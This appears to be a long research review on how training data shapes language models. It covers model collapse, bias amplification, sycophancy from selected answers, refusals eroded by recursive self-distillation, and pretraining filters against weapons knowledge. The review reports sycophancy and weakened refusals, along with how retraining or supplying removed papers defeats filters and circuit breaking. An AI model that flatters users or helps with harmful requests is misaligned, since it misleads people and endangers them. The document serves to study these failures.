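Some apparent sycophancy in base models may reflect skill at predicting text. One prompt in the opinion test describes Mark, who believes that research on interpreting models is worthwhile. This is followed by a question about whether most such research is on the wrong track, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". A base model may be predicting what Mark would say. Training on worse text could make it worse at this, which would lower its sycophancy score.

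Low-quality training data could also raise a model's sycophancy score without making it more deferential, by weakening its preference for correct answers. Suppose poor data cut the model's preference for a correct answer over a wrong one from 2 to 1. A user's claim that shifts this preference by 1.5 toward the wrong answer would now change the model's answer, even though the model gives the claim no more weight than before. A useful experiment would train one model on better text and another on the same amount of worse text, then give both the same post-training. It would measure separately how strongly each model prefers the correct answer and how far the user's claim shifts that preference, with a neutral reply as a control.

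## Training on text written by models: collapse, lost facts, bias and weakened refusals

OLMo 3 became more sycophantic after training on harmless-looking answers written by other models. This shows that text written by models can change a model's behavior even when it isn't false, rude or garbled. Model-written text is also hard to avoid, since about a quarter of web pages contained some in August 2026.

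The best-known danger of training on model-written text is model collapse, a loss of capability in which the model first loses rare content and later becomes less accurate. Such training can also make a model more biased or more willing to help with harm, and collapse doesn't fully explain either change.

### How copying loses rare content

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe a loop. A first model learns from human text and writes a dataset. A second model learns only from that dataset and writes another, and so on. Three kinds of error enter in each round:

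- Sampling error arises because a finite dataset leaves out some of what the model could have written.
- Expressivity error arises when the model can't represent its training data exactly, as when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks.
- Approximation error arises when the training procedure misses the best fit the model allows.

A model trained on its predecessor's output learns that model's errors and adds its own. Shumailov and colleagues call it early collapse when rare content begins to disappear, and late collapse when the output has little in common with the original data.

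Sampling error is enough to cause collapse even if the models are otherwise perfect. Suppose a fact makes up 0.1% of all statements, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 statements. The probability that none of them contains the fact is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If a fact is missing from the text one model generates, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. Other facts become more common by chance and take its place. If this process runs long enough, only one statement remains. Each statement's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data.

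In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) worked out how long this takes. For a word or fact that appears $m$ times in the original data,

$$P(\text{it survives } k \text{ rounds}) \;\geq\; 1 - e^{-m/k}$$

A fact that appears 100 times has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 rounds. A fact that appears once has about a 16% chance of lasting 10 rounds, according to the paper's more exact version of the formula.

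Numbers lose their variety in a similar way. Take 100 numbers, fit a bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 new numbers from the curve, and fit again. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. It comes out slightly too small, because that mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. With $n$ numbers per round, the expected variance is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2_{k+1}\big] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_k$$

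With $n = 100$, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, and 100 rounds keep $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the underestimate, so the average no longer falls. The variance in a typical chain still shrinks, because a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the starting value. The average stays level because a few chains have very large variance. Suresh and colleagues show that the spread approaches zero after roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round. On web-scale data, sampling error alone would therefore take very many rounds to do much damage to common content.

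Language models can degrade much faster than that. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue each 64-token block of the articles for another 64 tokens, then trained the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later rounds used only generated text, but the decline in performance was minor when each round kept a random tenth of the original data.

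By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about the design of medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The generated text had become more typical overall, but it also contained more sequences that the first model would almost never have written. Repetition didn't cause the decline, since penalising repeated phrases made the next models worse.

However, the experiment probably exaggerates the speed of collapse. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random. This removes unlikely wording in every round, whatever the size of the dataset.

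### Replacing old data or adding to it

When the OPT models trained only on generated text, each round's data replaced the previous round's. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) treats this fully synthetic training separately from training on a mixture with the original data, and the choice between them can determine whether a model collapses. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that models can avoid collapse if each round's output is added to the existing data instead of replacing it. The error then stays bounded however many rounds follow.

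Estimating an average shows why. Suppose the first model estimates the average of some quantity from $n$ real numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, and each later round draws $n$ new numbers around the latest estimate. If the new numbers replace the old ones, every round adds a fresh error with variance $\sigma^2/n$, and after $k$ models the total is $k\sigma^2/n$. If the numbers accumulate, the $k$-th batch is only one part in $k$ of the data, so its error adds only $1/k^2$ as much:

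$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{k^2}\right) \;<\; 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

At the hundredth model, the variance of the error is 100 times the first model's under replacement but about 1.63 times under accumulation, even though real data makes up only 1% of the accumulated data.

*Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* reports the same contrast in three more settings, including the fine-tuning of language models. It also argues that accumulation is the realistic assumption, because nobody deletes the web's old text in bulk.

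Accumulating data does not always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that it does so under the usual assumptions of statistical theory, even as the share of real data approaches zero. Without some of those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even when all the original data stays in the training set.

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that training fails in the long run if the share of real data mixed into each round gradually shrinks. The result for accumulation is different, even though the real share shrinks there too. The likely reason is that an accumulating dataset keeps the output of the early rounds, which is still close to the real data, whereas a mixing schedule combines real data only with the newest output.

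Retraining from the same starting point also seems to limit the damage. In one experiment in *SIGMA* (2026), each round trained the same original base model on newly generated text. A measure of output variety fell steadily but only mildly over 50 rounds.

### Whether a little model-written text is enough

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a more pessimistic result for regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from examples. Even one synthetic example per thousand can stop larger and larger training sets from improving the model.

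A simplified case makes this less surprising. Suppose a share $p$ of the examples comes from an earlier model whose answers are always too high by $b$. More data averages out the random errors, but the new model's answers stay too high by about $pb$. With $p = 0.001$, that is a thousandth of the earlier model's error. More data eventually stops helping, as the theory predicts, but the remaining error may be so small that few users would notice it.

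Much of the dispute over model collapse comes from differing definitions, as the title *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) suggests. Shumailov and colleagues use "collapse" for a decline over generations of models that can end in nonsense. Dohmatob and colleagues use it for a limit on how much additional data can help, which can occur without multiple generations.

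Real training resembles accumulation much more than replacement, because developers keep their archives and continue to collect human writing. It also has something in common with the regression setting, because growing datasets contain a lasting share of model-written text. But neither theory includes the whole process, in which many models write this text, people choose which of it to publish, and developers filter it again before training.

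Archived text from before 2022 preserves what a model knows about older subjects, but it contains nothing about events since then. The model has to learn about those from a web that mixes text written by people and by models, so rare facts about recent subjects are probably the most likely to be lost. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that early developers have an advantage because they collected their text before chatbots became common.

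There is little direct evidence on model collapse in current language models. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, describe research on its existence and severity as fragmented, with studies using different measures and sharing few tools. The success of the K2 models suggests that training on a large share of model-written text doesn't automatically ruin a model. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), who built *SynthSentry*, a detector for such text, fine-tuned models on contaminated data and found no loss of accuracy. But their experiments were very small and used text from a single round of generation.

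In Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, the researcher Pablo Villalobos expects the filters that already remove spam to remove poor AI text too. This seems plausible for repetitive or garbled text, but fluent synthetic text can pass a quality filter and still lack rare facts.

### Whether fluency outlasts facts

Myakala and colleagues also write that a collapsing model loses fluency last, so it still reads as competent while its answers get worse. The claim comes from *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, in which Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small assistant from Google, on Wikipedia text. They replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the passages with the previous model's continuations. After each round, they asked the model 500 MMLU questions on history, geography, religion and general facts.

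When a model was trained repeatedly on synthetic text, it went through three stages. It first kept its knowledge, then gave wrong answers in the right format and with high confidence, and finally stopped following instructions and produced gibberish. With 25% synthetic text, the second stage began only in the later of about 15 training rounds. With 50%, it began around the middle. With 100%, it began early and the third soon followed.

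One question was about what two groups in ancient India had jointly opposed. In the 50% run, the model gave the correct answer for several rounds, then settled on a wrong one, with a probability of 90% in round 6 and 98% in round 11. The original model had also answered this question wrongly, with a probability of 77%, which makes the example less clear.

The wider evidence that models can stay fluent while getting facts wrong is mixed. In a run on general Wikipedia text, accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points per round, perplexity on ordinary text rose towards 170, and the model's output used a narrower vocabulary. An automatic coherence score also declined at every share of synthetic text. The models kept answering in the expected format for a while, but were already getting worse at predicting and writing normal prose. With fully synthetic text, knowledge and coherence collapsed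 at about the same time.

The study also has no run on real text alone. Repeated fine-tuning on a narrow set of passages can lower MMLU scores even without synthetic text, as happened in the experiment on bias described next. An unknown part of the decline may therefore come from the fine-tuning itself rather than from model-written data. A further test compared ways of wording the questions, but its reported results are inconsistent. The paper's text gives average accuracies between 41% and 72%, while the scale of the matching graph ends at 35%.

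Keisha and colleagues slowed the decline about fifteenfold by training on passages about world religions. They measured this only on questions about that subject, so the result may mean that a model keeps knowledge it continues to be trained on. It doesn't show that the model kept its knowledge of other subjects.

The model seems to have lost the facts, so its confidently wrong answers are not evidence of dishonesty. At most, the experiment supports the conclusion that answers can become less accurate before their format deteriorates.

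### Bias over repeated rounds

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether repeated training on model-written biographies strengthens the link between gender and occupation, and they included a run on human text. They first trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote a new set of biographies, which served as training data for the next round.

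To produce the new text, they had the model continue the first 30 tokens of each real biography, so that about half of the resulting text was synthetic. In a second version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples from the same profession. They also compared training the same model from round to round with starting each round again from an earlier model and changing only the data.

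To measure bias, they showed the model real biographies and had it choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession $c$, they compared its accuracy on men's and women's biographies, $a_{c,\text{men}}$ and $a_{c,\text{women}}$, and combined the differences into one number:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c=1}^{28}\left(a_{c,\text{men}} - a_{c,\text{women}}\right)^2}$$

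A gap of zero means the model recognises men and women equally well in every profession. The table compares the models after one round of training on human text and four more rounds on either human or synthetic text.

| Text in the four further rounds | Training | MMLU | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after one round on human text) | – | 42.1 | 13.2 |
| Human biographies | Same model | 34.6 | 12.6 |
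| Continued openings | Same model | 33.8 | 20.4 |
| Continued openings | New start each round | 39.3 | 18.3 |
| Written from examples | Same model | 26.9 | 13.9 |
| Written from examples | New start each round | 39.4 | 19.7 |

MMLU scores fell by 7.5 points in the control trained on human text and by 8.3 points with synthetic text made by continuing openings, so nearly all of the loss in general knowledge came from repeated training on the same narrow kind of text. The synthetic text did increase bias, since the gender gap grew by 7.2 points with it and hardly changed with human text.

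That is better evidence than the researchers' argument that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. They rely partly on perplexity, which improved from 16.1 to 10.6 over five rounds of continued openings, but they measured it on each round's own training text. Model-written biographies are easier to predict than human ones, so a lower score doesn't show that the model became better at predicting language in general. The researchers also describe general performance as comparatively stable, although after five rounds the MMLU score had lost more than half of its margin over guessing.

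The order of events is clearer in the first rounds. After one round of continued openings, the gap had risen from 13.2 to 15.8, while MMLU had barely moved, from 42.1 to 42.0. With biographies written from examples and one continuously trained model, the gap rose to 18.8 by the second round, then fell to 13.5 by the fifth as MMLU dropped to the guessing rate. The gap probably fell because the model was losing its ability to tell professions apart, and so had fewer chances to treat men and women differently, rather than because it had become fairer.

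In some professions, the gender gap in recognition grew substantially over five rounds of continued openings. The gap in favour of female nurses grew from 9 to 43 percentage points, and the gap in favour of male attorneys grew from 21 to 49. In other professions, the gap varied without a trend. For physicians it went from 15 points to 29, 15, 5, 44 and 12, which suggests that a difference of a few points in the overall figure could be chance.

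Two other tests of bias gave conflicting results. A score for gendered stereotypes doubled in the same run, from 0.51 to 1.02. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an almost identical alternative, the rate fell from 57.8% to 55.6% (50% is neutral). The researchers report neither result for the human control.

The random loss of rare content can't explain much of the growth in bias. Each profession had about 1,000 biographies. If 80% of them described women, random resampling would typically move that share up or down by a little over one percentage point per round. The openings that the model continued also fixed many details in advance, often including the person's gender.

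A more likely cause is that the model systematically writes what is typical. Its continuations usually stayed closer in meaning to the opening than human ones did. If a model gives female attorneys slightly more stereotyped careers than they really have, the next model learns the exaggerated pattern and can exaggerate it further. Keeping the dataset large protects against random loss, but not against an error repeated in the same direction each round.

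All of this evidence comes from one very small model and concerns gender and occupation in English biographies. *Bias Amplification* (Ze Wang, Zekun Wu and others, 2025) raises a related concern about language models as "increasingly biased media". The biographies can't show whether political bias also grows while ordinary capability holds steady.

### Refusals weakened by self-distillation

Developers also deliberately train models on their own output to improve them. One method is self-distillation, in which the same model acts as teacher and student. Along with the request, the teacher receives extra text, such as an instruction or a user's comment. The student learns to answer as the teacher would, but without the extra text. The improved student can then become the next teacher.

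In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that repeating this can unexpectedly weaken refusals. The open models they used initially refused or safely answered a small set of harmful requests. The extra text was harmless, and at first it left the models' refusals unchanged or made them more likely. Over repeated rounds, however, the models became more willing to help with harmful requests, including many kinds absent from training. The same happened when a simulated user gave friendly feedback and praised the refusals.

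The models' scores on school mathematics and on following instructions didn't fall, so safety changed before capability. Training for much longer eventually produced repetitive or meaningless output, as in ordinary collapse.

The behaviour that spread had been rare, so the loss of rare content can't explain the result. The models began by refusing everything in the training set. If they had only copied their own answers, refusals should have stayed dominant or become more common.

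Two controls support this. When the researchers trained the models directly on their first set of safe answers, the models became slightly less willing to help with harmful requests. When they kept the original model as a fixed teacher, safety didn't decline either. Safety declined only when the teacher changed along with the student, so this effect differs from the loss of refusals that can follow a single round of fine-tuning on harmless text.

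The researchers suggest that the extra text slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that repetition amplifies the shift. Whether the model refuses depends largely on those words. In an invented example, a model refuses 99% of the time (log-odds of 4.6). If each round lowers the log-odds by 0.5, the model refuses only 40% of the time after ten. With a fixed teacher, the shift happens only once, and the model still refuses 98% of the time.

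Measurements of the trained models partly fit this account, because the largest changes were in the opening words. But a constant shift doesn't fully explain the results. The extra text didn't make the original models more willing to help with harm, so its effect must have changed as the models drifted. The researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis and leave open which kinds of extra text cause the problem.

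The effect was stronger in larger models, across sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but in earlier experiments with ordinary fine-tuning, larger models were less easily damaged. The researchers think larger models respond more strongly to the extra text, which gives the student more to learn.

It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. For each run, the researchers selected the stage of training with the most misalignment on a validation set, after excluding models whose output had broken down, so their results show how bad the effect can get rather than what a typical run produces. Harmless requests chosen at random didn't weaken refusals, but the researchers could find some that did. They tested only two families of models, and none of their runs used self-distillation to improve a skill such as programming. A developer who uses it that way would be wise to test refusals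 after every few rounds.

### Selection can improve a model and pass on a preference

In most of the experiments on collapse and bias, researchers fed a model's output back into training without checking it. Developers usually generate many answers and train only on those that pass a test or that people prefer. A model trained on answers selected this way can become better than the model that wrote them.

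Suppose a selector keeps answers of type A with probability $w_A$ and answers of type B with probability $w_B$, and each new model reproduces the frequencies it was trained on. After $k$ rounds,

$$\text{odds of A against B} = \text{original odds} \times \left(\frac{w_A}{w_B}\right)^{k}$$

Suppose the selector keeps every correct answer but only half of the wrong ones. A model that starts with 60% correct answers reaches 92% after three rounds of selection. An imperfect selector can therefore raise accuracy substantially, as long as it favours correct answers. Myakala and colleagues cite work in which verifying the synthetic data restores the normal benefit of training on more of it.

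Selection can't bring back a fact that the model no longer produces, and it can speed up the loss of rare content if the selector favors typical answers.

The formula also applies to traits that nobody intended to select. If people keep agreeing answers only 1.2 times as often as disagreeing ones, a model that begins with equal numbers of both will agree 86% of the time after ten rounds. Ferbach, Bertrand and others (2024) proved, according to Myakala and colleagues, that repeated training on curated output optimises human preferences when the curation is reliable. This is useful if people prefer accurate and considerate answers, but it encourages flattery if they prefer to be flattered. The preference can also be hard to see in the selected text, as it was in OLMo 3's preference pairs.

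Web text goes through a similar process when people publish the AI answers they like and discard the rest. This probably removes much of the nonsense seen in laboratory tests of collapse, but it doesn't remove a slant that those people share.

Whether selection protects alignment therefore depends on what the selector checks. Developers can choose text for its safety, and some write synthetic text for that purpose. But a selector that checks only that mathematical answers are correct does not favour a fair model over a biased one, or a model that refuses dangerous requests over one that fulfils them. Bias and refusals could then change unchecked, even while benchmark scores rise with every round.

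## Filtering text out of the training data: what it makes safer and what it costs

A filter on human-written text, like a selector of model-written answers, can act only on what it scores. Developers filter for three main purposes. Quality filters remove pages that teach a model little for the computation they use. Knowledge filters remove pages that would teach it something dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. Behaviour filters remove pages that set a bad example, such as racist abuse.

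A quality filter works if it makes the model more capable, a knowledge filter if it makes the model less capable in one narrow area, and a behaviour filter if it makes the model behave better, regardless of its capabilities. The toxicity filters that Longpre and colleagues tested in 2023 made models less abusive but slightly worse at recognising abuse. The evidence that filtering makes a model safer is strongest for knowledge filters.

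### How one filter works

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a filter that Anthropic built against text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The work took four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on examples of harmful and harmless text, so that it could score any document for harmfulness.
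2. They compared this classifier with several others, from a simple list of dangerous names to a prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had no test documents with known labels, so they had Claude write some. Its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions served as harmless documents. For the harmful ones, a version without refusals answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons.
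3. They chose a threshold for the score.
4. They removed every document that scored above it and trained a model from scratch on the rest. For comparison they trained a second model on the same number of unfiltered documents.

A classifier's precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful documents that it flags. The F1 score combines the two and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.96, and the small model had 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers used the small model for that.

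The researchers also tried adding Claude as a second step, but the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the model-written test documents. A good test score for the classifier therefore doesn't guarantee a safer model.

### Why filters remove so much harmless text

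Dangerous pages are rare, so even an accurate classifier can remove far more harmless pages than harmful ones. If a share $\pi$ of all documents is harmful, and the classifier flags a fraction $r$ of the harmful documents and a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

In an example with invented numbers, 0.1% of a billion documents are harmful, and a classifier flags 95% of the harmful documents and 2% of the harmless ones. Filtering out the flagged documents removes 950,000 harmful documents and about 20 million harmless ones, so the classifier's precision is only 4.5%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, the same classifier would have a precision of 98% and an F1 score of 0.96.

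A second classifier that rereads only the flagged documents can reduce the number of harmless documents lost. Suppose it confirms 95% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The number of harmless documents lost falls to about 2 million, but the number of harmful documents that stay in the training data nearly doubles, from 50,000 to 97,500.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of this kind for removing knowledge related to biological weapons. A language model extracted key terms from about 24,000 biology papers. The first stage flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the more scientific midtraining documents. A classifier then reviewed the flagged midtraining documents and cleared nearly half, leaving 5.0% of all midtraining documents to remove. The classifier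 needed less than 1% of the computation used for training.

Text that would help someone build a biological weapon can hardly make up 8% of the web, so most of the removed pages were probably harmless. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. This did not visibly lower scores on general benchmarks, perhaps because plenty of text remained. The researchers had to repeat only a small part of it to train the filtered models on the same number of tokens.

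### Removing dangerous knowledge

Anthropic's filter lowered the model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the margin over guessing:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

The model showed no significant loss in MMLU, prose, code or ordinary chemistry and biology. The mathematics results were noisier and varied with the threshold. The 2.9-point drop in weapons knowledge is larger than the margins of error of 0.4, but it is small, and the model knew little about weapons to begin with. The experiment therefore can't show how much a filter would achieve in a model that knows a lot about them.

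The benchmark may also understate the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions in WMDP right. A model can therefore beat the 25% expected from random guessing by using test-taking tricks, and filtering out weapons text would not prevent that. To measure knowledge more directly, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives.

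One study compared models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. In the second version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They scored about the same as the unfiltered model on MMLU questions outside biology and on tests of common sense and reading.

### Resistance to later training

Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it, and safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards in the same study. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal response to dangerous text, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores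 on dangerous biology. This makes sense if post-training mostly hides dangerous knowledge, while filtering keeps the model from learning it.

The protection is still limited. The attack used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and an attacker who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. It is unknown how much truly dangerous text an attacker would need.

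Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstract this way, so the two methods work well together, but no combination of them resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. This weakness could be useful if the model stays on its developer's servers, because the developer could let only trusted biologists use the model with a database of the missing material.

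### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole document, even if only one sentence in it is dangerous. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford therefore used a classifier that labels each token as medical or not. In one version of their method, the model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces those tokens, so the model doesn't see them either.

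They trained models with 521 million parameters on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the model's predictions of biology papers, which they wanted to preserve. To express the effect in terms of computation, they calculated

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0}$$

where $C$ is the computation used to train the filtered model, and $C_0$ is what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token filtering. It grew with model size under both methods.

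The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks because the models covered only about two orders of magnitude of computation, so the estimate must extend the unfiltered curve far below the smallest model tested. Measuring prediction loss also favours token filtering, which directly removes training on the predictions being measured. The exam results are better evidence. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. On common health questions, another model rated the token-filtered models' answers about four times less relevant and ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a milder effect on these answers.

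Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier can still remove a capability if the developer lowers its threshold and trains with enough computation. A lower threshold catches more of the unwanted text but also removes more harmless text.

### Ignorance is not good character

Filtering knowledge out of the training data reduces the risk of harm by removing a capability, but it doesn't change the model's alignment. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no training as assistants, and the tests measured their knowledge, not whether they would help an attacker. A model that lacks the knowledge might still comply with an attacker's request but produce nonsense, and it might give a useful answer if the attacker pasted in a paper that the filter had removed.

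Behaviour filters, which are meant to change alignment, seem less reliable. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to retrain than models trained on unfiltered data, and prompts containing several examples could make them misbehave.

The researchers' suggested explanation is that dangerous technical knowledge is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily reconstruct it. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from ordinary text. This explanation would fit the 4chan experiment, in which models trained on some toxic text were easier to correct. It remains a hypothesis, because nobody has removed both kinds of text from the same training set and compared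 the results. Tice and colleagues may have found an exception, since removing most pages about AI improved their models' behaviour.

### Whether quality filters change political views

Quality filters could change a model's values by accident, for example if pages with certain political views tend to score higher. Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering made generated text more toxic, so it can affect behaviour. The best evidence on political views comes from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), in which Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues took large random samples from the training data of three open model families and had language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

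| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, with the widest margin in the post-training data, which contains the least political text. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning news articles in a test.

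The researchers then measured the stance of each dataset on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection:

$$\text{stance} = \frac{\text{supporting} - \text{opposing}}{\text{supporting} + \text{opposing}}$$

The terms are numbers of documents, so the result ranges from −1 to 1. The stances in the four pretraining and midtraining datasets were on the same side of every issue, with an average correlation of 0.96. The two least curated datasets, The Pile and RefinedWeb, differed from the Olmo 3 data in how strong their stances were on foreign and economic policy. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation has only a limited effect on political content. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in source and year. A direct test would compare the same pages before and after one filter.

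To measure the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each statement across 72 wordings. The Olmo 3 base model's stances correlated at 0.91 with those in its midtraining data. For several reasons, this high correlation may not be strong evidence that the model absorbed its politics from the data.

The correlation is based on only eight points, one for each issue, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.98. It also isn't specific to the model's own data, because any dataset with a correlation of 0.96 with the midtraining data must have a correlation of at least 0.76 with the model, even if the model never trained on it. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the model's stances are as strong as the data's, since a model with stances exactly half as strong on every issue would have a perfect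 correlation. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66, and the interval included zero.

Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not a cause. To find out whether filtering changes the political leaning of a model's answers, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered data and compare their answers to the same questions. They would need the same kind of experiment to test for effects on honesty or sycophancy, which the study did not measure.

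### African American Language

Filters remove some kinds of harmless text more than others. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 training datasets for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammar. According to their detector, it appeared in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered dataset, and in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

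Those two datasets differ in more than their filters. C4 allows a cleaner comparison because it exists with and without a blocklist of offensive words. The blocklist removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those the detector labelled as African American Language.

The researchers also ran 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of them were more likely to remove text in African American Language than text in White Mainstream English, the variety typical of Wikipedia. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

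The detector is a serious weakness in this evidence. Three native speakers checked a sample of its hits in C4 and confirmed fewer than half. They confirmed only 23% of its high-confidence hits. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The comparison of filters used only high-confidence hits, so some of the pages that the filters scored low may have been spam. But spam is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since earlier studies also found that toxicity and language filters disfavour this variety.

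Keeping every such page wouldn't solve the problem either. The annotators judged that about half of the C4 texts with features of African American Language probably weren't written by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the style on social media. A developer who wants a model to understand these speakers would do better to look for good sources than to loosen the filter. Deas and colleagues didn't train any models, so they didn't measure how the missing text affects a model's behaviour.

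### Queer slang

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang from subtitles, podcasts and Reddit. The toxicity classifier used to filter Dolma, the training data of earlier Olmo models, flagged 7.8% of them as toxic, and another classifier, HateBERT, flagged 31.2%. The mistakes involved drag terms such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) as well as reclaimed slurs.

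They also measured how well small models trained on 25 data mixes predicted these sentences. Models trained on mixes based on Common Crawl generally did better than those based on FineWeb, a more processed selection of the same archive. This suggests that both the choice of pages and the toxicity filter matter, but the mixes differ in too many ways to identify one filter as the cause. With every mix, the models were worse at predicting slang from Black and Latin American communities than slang not tied to an ethnic group.

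The models that predicted the slang better tended to show more prejudice on WinoQueer, a test of bias against queer people, though the correlation was weak (−0.34 between prediction error and bias) and could be chance. Veloso and colleagues suspect that datasets with more queer slang also contain more hostile text about queer people. When they trained a one-billion-parameter Olmo model further on their own harmless examples, it became better at the slang and less biased. So filtering out all text about a group may make a model less prejudiced but also less able to understand the group, whereas training on good text about the group might help with both.

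### Mentions of women and transgender people

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. One filter, a list of sexual words that developers had used for C4, flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. The rates were 61.4% for sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% for those that mentioned men.

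These rates apply only to sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they can differ between groups even when a filter treats the groups alike. Suppose the word list flags 100 of 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag 30 more about the first group and 110 more about the second. The word list then accounts for 77% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 48% of those about the second, although it flagged 1% of all sentences about each. On ordinary web text, the rates could differ between groups by more or less than the published rates do.

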